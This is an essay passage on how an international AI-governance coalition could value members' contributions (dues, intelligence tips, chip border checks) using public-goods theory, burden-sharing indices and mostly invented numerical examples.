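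A coalition could avoid judging motives by counting a refusal to sell chips only while its own rules require it. An American refusal to sell to a Chinese company, for example, would count while China remained outside the agreement, but not once China had joined and put its data centres under monitoring.

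## How could one scheme weigh such different contributions?

A coalition can check chips against a register, confirm a tip by inspecting the site, and time how long a host keeps inspectors waiting. To set dues or hand out rewards, it would also have to decide how many recovered chips are worth one confirmed tip. No AI agreement has tried this. These contributions have no natural exchange rate, partly because extra effort doesn't have the same effect in every kind of work.

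### Money adds up, but tips and border checks don't

*From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) describes three ways individual efforts can combine into a shared result. Under summation, the group gets the total of what its members supply. Dues work this way, since a dollar from Kenya buys as much as a dollar from Japan. Under the best-shot rule, the group gets only the largest single effort. Intelligence is close to this, because one good source on a hidden data centre can be enough. Under the weakest-link rule, the group gets only the smallest effort. Export controls are close to this, because smugglers look for the border with the fewest checks.

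Suppose three members make efforts of 10, 40 and 50. The result is 100 if efforts add up (summation), 50 if only the largest counts (best-shot) and 10 if only the smallest counts (weakest-link). If the middle member raises its effort from 40 to 45, the sum rises by 5 but the other two results don't change. Five units of credit would be right for paying dues but too generous for satellite monitoring or cargo searches.

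Few tasks fit these rules exactly. If one member's source would spot 80% of hidden sites and another's, working independently, would spot 50%, together they would spot 90%. The weaker source adds 10 points, which is more than nothing but far less than 50. Nor do all smugglers find the weakest border. In a correction to the 1983 paper, Hirshleifer gave a formula for cases between summation and weakest-link. It ranks the contributions *x* from smallest to largest and gives each a weight *w*:

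*X* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

The scheme becomes summation if every weight is 1, and the weakest-link rule if the first weight is 1 and the rest are 0. Suppose, with invented figures, that three transit countries stop 10%, 40% and 50% of smuggled chips, and that their weights are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Raising the weakest country's share by 10 percentage points adds 7 points to the joint result, while the same improvement in the strictest country adds 1.

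The rule also affects how tempting it is to leave the work to others. Hirshleifer concluded that groups fall less far short of what they need under weakest-link than under summation, and further short under best-shot. When the country with the weakest border cuts its checks, its own safety falls by the full amount, while a country with the second-best intelligence source can drop it and lose little. Laboratory games in Harrison and Hirshleifer's *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (1989) strongly confirmed the theory. This suggests that intelligence needs a credit scheme more than border checks do. But a transit hub earns money from the trade it is supposed to check, so it may relax its checks even if that makes it somewhat less safe.

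### Four members and three valuations

In the following invented example, four members owe a coalition 1,000 in total. A has strong intelligence services, chips pass through B on their way elsewhere, C pays only cash, and D hosts a shared laboratory.

| Member | Dues | In-kind work, by own claim | By standard rate | By judged results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 300 | 150 | 280 |
| B | 100 | 40 | 60 | 300 |
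| C | 250 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 250 | 120 | 80 | 50 |

The standard rate is a common price list, like the one the UN uses for soldiers. For judged results, a panel estimates how much each member's work reduced the danger. B's claim is low because a few customs officers cost little, but the panel thinks many smuggled chips would have got through without them. D's laboratory was expensive and has been used little.

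A, B and D contribute work in kind, and C contributes 250 in cash. A contributes the most if the coalition uses the members' own claims, C if it uses the standard rate, and B if it uses judged results. The coalition could honestly publish any of these rankings.

That comparison leaves out the cash that A, B and D still pay. Suppose the coalition lets credit cover up to half of a member's dues. By its own claim, A would then supply 300 in work and 200 in cash. A's total of work and cash is the largest under all three valuations, mostly because A owes the most. As a share of dues, A's total is the largest under members' own claims, but B ranks first under the other two valuations.

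The cap keeps the common budget fairly stable across valuation methods. The coalition would raise 640 in cash using the members' own claims, 720 using the standard rate and 700 using judged results. Without a cap, it would raise only 370 using judged results, because A would pay 120 and the coalition would owe B 200. The choice of method still matters to individual members. D would pay 130 in cash by its own claim and 200 by judged results, so it would hardly be neutral about which method to use.

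### A single index

*Burdensharing and Its Discontents* (Mallory, Germanovich and colleagues, 2024) presents an index of allied defence contributions, built at the request of the US defence secretary's office. The index combines inputs, such as spending on equipment, with outputs, such as the ability to move forces by air. By this measure, the United States carries about 47% of the burden of collective defence in Europe and Asia. It supplies more air forces, naval forces and intelligence assets than its allies, which supply more personnel and ground forces.

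Voters can understand a single number, and a coalition can compare it with each member's share of joint income. With only one number, a government also can't pick whichever ranking flatters it, as Spain did with NATO's figures.

The main difficulty with an index is choosing the weights. In the example, A's work is worth 150 at the standard rate and C's cash is worth 250. If the index counted each unit of work as 1.7 units of cash, A would score 255 and overtake C. No measurement can show whether 1.7 is right, so A and C would have to bargain over it. Adding the parts together would also let a member make up for an open border with more satellite images. Multiplying them would prevent that, since a zero on any part would make the whole score zero. But a country with no intelligence service would then score zero even if it did everything else well.

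The choice of what to count matters as much as the weights. CSIS's *Pulling Their Weight*, a 2024 analysis of NATO, counted police, courts, fire services, aid to Ukraine and the shift away from Russian energy alongside defence spending. On that definition, at least 13 allies were already spending more than 4% of GDP. Lithuania's energy shift alone counted for 3.21% of GDP. But CSIS measured that shift by the fall in the value of Lithuania's energy imports from Russia, and the real cost to Lithuania was only the extra it paid for replacements. If it had found equally cheap oil elsewhere, it would have earned the same score at almost no cost. CSIS warned that a wider count could let in miscellaneous spending that adds nothing to the alliance.

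*Measuring the Burden of Alliance Activities* (Hildebrandt, 1990) proposed an index that counts only the part of a contribution that benefits other members. It divides that part by the member's national income plus the benefit it receives from the others. Suppose a country has an income of 1,000 and spends 40 on enforcement, half of which benefits others, while the others' work is worth 30 to it. Its burden is 20 divided by 1,030, or about 1.9%. This index would give more credit to the Netherlands, whose export decisions mostly protect other countries, than to a member that counted the security of its own networks as a contribution. But somebody has to estimate, for every task, the share that benefits others, and doubling that estimate doubles the score.

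An index could also measure what the coalition would lose without each member. Suppose enforcement is worth 1,000 when A and B both contribute, 400 without A's intelligence and nothing without B's border checks. The coalition would lose 600 without A and 1,000 without B, which adds up to 1,600 for a result worth 1,000. A Shapley split, which averages what each member adds over every order in which they could join, would give A 300 and B 700. That split is sensible, but the members would need to agree on what enforcement would be worth in situations that never happened.

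### Duties first, credit for extras

Under the MIRI draft treaty, declaring chips and admitting inspectors are duties, while helping to detect dangerous work in outside states is optional. A coalition could make the same distinction when it counts contributions, and give credit only for work beyond the duties. It could deal with neglected duties separately from the count, since the draft lets the Executive Council require additional monitoring, make the member give up AI hardware or call for sanctions.

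This design suits border checks particularly well. When the joint result depends mostly on the member that does the least, a minimum that everyone must reach does more good than a reward for the best performers. The minimum also keeps the coalition from paying members for things they have already promised to do.

In the example, though, it would treat B badly. If checking chips in transit is a duty, B gets no credit and pays its 100 in full, even though the panel judged its work the most valuable. At the standard rate, A would get 150 of credit and D would get 80, so the coalition would collect 770. While members were drafting the rules, B would argue that its checks went beyond the duty, and every other member would argue the same about its own specialty. One answer is to pay for B's scanners and officers from the common budget, so that B neither loses money nor earns credit.

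The line between required contributions and those that earn credit would also have to move. If one member developed a better way to detect covert training, the coalition would want everyone to use it, but requiring it would end the inventor's credit. Giving the inventor credit for a fixed period, somewhat like a patent, would preserve the incentive to invent.

### Several measures with no total

The coalition could publish a few figures for each member, such as dues paid, confirmed tips and the share of registered chips that inspectors could find, without ever combining them. It would then need no exchange rate, and the comparisons it could still make would be fewer but safer. In the example, only two of the six possible pairs have the same winner under all three valuations: A's work is worth more than D's, and C's cash is worth more than D's work. The other four comparisons depend on the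 method, so a scheme without a total would leave them open.

Public pledges might also help members coordinate. *All It Takes Is One* (2021) reports experiments in which groups had to reach a threshold without knowing exactly where it was. When the result depended on the lowest contribution, this uncertainty made groups much more likely to miss the threshold, because others couldn't make up for one low contribution. When contributions were added together, the uncertainty didn't affect how much people contributed. Non-binding pledges made groups more likely to reach the threshold in both cases, especially when the lowest contribution decided the result. An AI coalition would face similar uncertainty, since nobody knows how many smuggled chips it could safely tolerate.

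The main objection to separate figures is that they don't lead to any decision. A treasury can't deduct unrelated measures from its dues, and every government would announce the measure on which it did best. Publishing the figures is also risky, because a table showing which member checks the fewest shipments would help smugglers. The coalition could share exact figures among members and publish only broad grades, although professional smugglers probably already know which ports are weak.

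### A bargain without a count

The simplest design keeps no accounts of each state's contributions. The United States and China would agree on who pays for the common body and what each will do, and other states would join on terms those two had set. The MIRI draft is close to this, because only Council members pay dues.

There is a reasonable case for not counting contributions at all. No government could inflate a contribution that nobody counted, and officials would spend their time looking for chips instead of valuing contributions. Both powers would watch for covert training runs anyway. Hirshleifer's theory offers some support. He argued that survival in a disaster may depend on everyone doing their duty, much as in the weakest-link rule, and that this explains why people in disasters behave so unselfishly. If governments came to see superintelligence that way, they might contribute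 without needing credit.

Unlike people in a flood, who can see the water, governments disagree about how dangerous AI is, and a transit country that doubts the danger has little reason to annoy its own traders. A bargain between two powers also leaves open who will pay for its checks. Without a record of contributions, each power would know its own work in detail and the other's mostly by rumour, so both could easily believe they do more than half and come to resent how little the other seems to do.

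### Thresholds or proportional rewards

A coalition that rewards contributions can do so in proportion to the work or reward only members that reach a set threshold. A threshold gives members a reason to stop just above it. Many NATO allies did this with the target of 2% of GDP, according to the first figures they reported for 2025 spending.

A small invented model shows what each kind of reward does. Suppose *e* units of work cost a member *e*²/(2*k*), where *k* measures its capacity, and nobody would do the work unpaid. With a proportional reward of 1 per unit, each member works until the next unit costs 1, which happens at *e* = *k*. With a reward for reaching a line, the coalition pays members that reach it 1 for each unit up to the line, and pays the others nothing.

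| | Proportional reward | Line at 80 | Line at 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small member (*k* = 20) | 20 | 0 | 30 |
| Medium member (*k* = 60) | 60 | 80 | 30 |
| Large member (*k* = 150) | 150 | 80 | 30 |
| Total work, and total paid | 230 | 160 | 90 |
| Lowest effort | 20 | 0 | 30 |

With the line at 80, the small member gives up, because reaching it would cost 160 for a reward of 80. The large member stops at 80, although it would have done 150 for a proportional reward. With the line at 30, the coalition gets the least work in total, but the lowest effort is 30, up from 20 under a proportional reward, and the coalition spends less than half as much. So a proportional reward is better for contributions that add up, and a low line is better for border checks. A line also lets a member slightly below it gain the whole reward with a little padding, so auditors would need to look hardest at members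 that only just pass.

The choice between proportional rewards and a single threshold may also depend on what the reward is. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) describes three things that leading AI states could share: resources such as computing power, access to AI systems, and money from company profits or taxes. Dennis and colleagues suggest that tying these benefits to compliance with safety protocols could encourage states to cooperate. Money and computing time divide easily, so a coalition could hand them out in proportion to each state's contribution. Permission to buy chip-making equipment is closer to a yes-or-no decision, which suits a threshold. Dennis and colleagues also note that markets might spread many of AI's benefits without any help. A reward that states would get anyway won't change what they do.

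### Who audits when rivals share a council?

Under the MIRI draft, the Technical Body would have to do most of the counting, and Washington and Beijing both control it. The Executive Council appoints its Director-General for four years, can renew the appointment once, and can recall the Director-General at any point in the process the draft allows. Any Council member can veto the body's decisions. A Director-General who wanted a second term would need both governments to agree, and would probably not get one after finding that either had inflated its contribution. A single, longer term would remove this pressure, though the Council could still recall the Director-General.

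The Council also reviews whether seizures of chips and other protective actions were necessary and proportionate. Because it acts by consensus, the United States or China could presumably block a finding against its own seizures.

Rivalry has some use in an audit. If only the United States and China pay dues, any credit for one means that either the other pays more or the Technical Body spends less. Each would therefore examine the other's claims closely, but each would also gain by rejecting honest ones.

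Agreeing on what a contribution is worth separately from checking whether it was delivered would help. If the two governments agreed on values in advance, as ITER's members did for its components, auditors would only have to establish facts, such as whether a scanner works or whether inspectors got in. The draft already requires both the party requesting a challenge inspection and the party being inspected to approve the inspection team. A coalition could choose auditors the same way.

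Some contributions would still need judgment, and for those a panel could use the median of its estimates. Suppose five assessors value B's border checks at 240, 260, 280, 300 and 310. If the assessor who favors 300 enters 0 instead to hurt B, the average falls from 278 to 218, but the median falls only from 280 to 260. This protects B against one hostile assessor but not against three, so most of the panel should come from states outside the rivalry, if both powers accept that any such states exist.

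The members could also reverse the veto, so that an audit stands unless both powers reject it. The World Trade Organization has a similar rule, under which a ruling takes effect unless every member, including the winner, agrees to drop it. The United States still obstructed the system by refusing to approve new judges for the appeals body, which could no longer hear new cases from December 2019. A power that dislikes an auditor's findings can usually withhold what the auditor needs to operate, so the voting rule offers only limited protection.

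### How small states fare

In the example, B's border checks are worth 60 at the standard rate and 300 by judged results, but B gets the same credit of 50 either way because it owes so little. B therefore has no financial reason to do better than the standard rate requires. If the coalition paid B the other 250 in cash, the coalition's income under judged results would fall from 700 to 450. The payment could still be worthwhile if smugglers would otherwise send most of their chips through B.

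Richer members could also pay for better checks on B's border. *Foreign aid and weakest-link international public goods* (Lei, Tucker and Vesely, 2007) sets out a model that shows why the form of this help matters. Suppose, with invented figures, that a rich country has an income of 1,050, a poor one has 50, and each prefers to put a tenth of its income into border checks. The poor country spends 5, so the rich one gains nothing by spending more than 5 on its own border. If the rich country sends cash, the poor one spends only a tenth of the gift on checks. The rich country does best to send 50, which brings both borders up to 10. If it sends scanners and trained staff instead, the whole gift goes into checks, and it does best to provide 52.5 at each border. The poor country then spends nothing of its own on checks, but everybody is much safer.

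Lei and colleagues compared cash with help in kind in an experiment with 140 students in New Zealand. In most sessions, a richer and a poorer player stayed together for 30 rounds. Each round they could give to each other and then contribute, and the lower of their two totals decided the result for both. The researchers chose payoffs under which cash and help in kind should, in theory, work equally well. In practice, cash worked better when the richer player had 6.25 of the pair's 10 units, and help in kind worked better when the richer player had 8.25. Given a choice, richer players preferred to help in kind in both cases, even where it wasn't in their interest. Donors couldn't attach conditions, as a coalition could, so the results may understate what cash can do. They still suggest that a coalition should send equipment and staff to its poorest transit countries, and give the donor credit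 for work on another country's border.

Small states would also have little say over how others value their work. Under the MIRI draft, they may recommend amendments, but the Council doesn't have to adopt them and can amend the agreement alone. All parties would attend a review conference every three years, where B could raise objections. Dennis and colleagues want low- and middle-income countries to take part in decisions about AI governance, and warn that powerful states could use access to AI's benefits to push weaker ones into policies against their interests. A coalition that scored contributions and controlled access to chips would have that power.

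But transit hubs also have leverage. Hirshleifer observed that under the weakest-link rule each member in effect has a veto over the total. B has no vote on the Council, but it can undo much of the others' work by inspecting fewer crates. If the coalition paid B according to how much danger its inspections removed, B could inspect less, wait for the danger to grow and then ask for more money. B would gain less from doing this if it received a fixed payment for each officer and scanner, agreed in advance and conditional on random checks.
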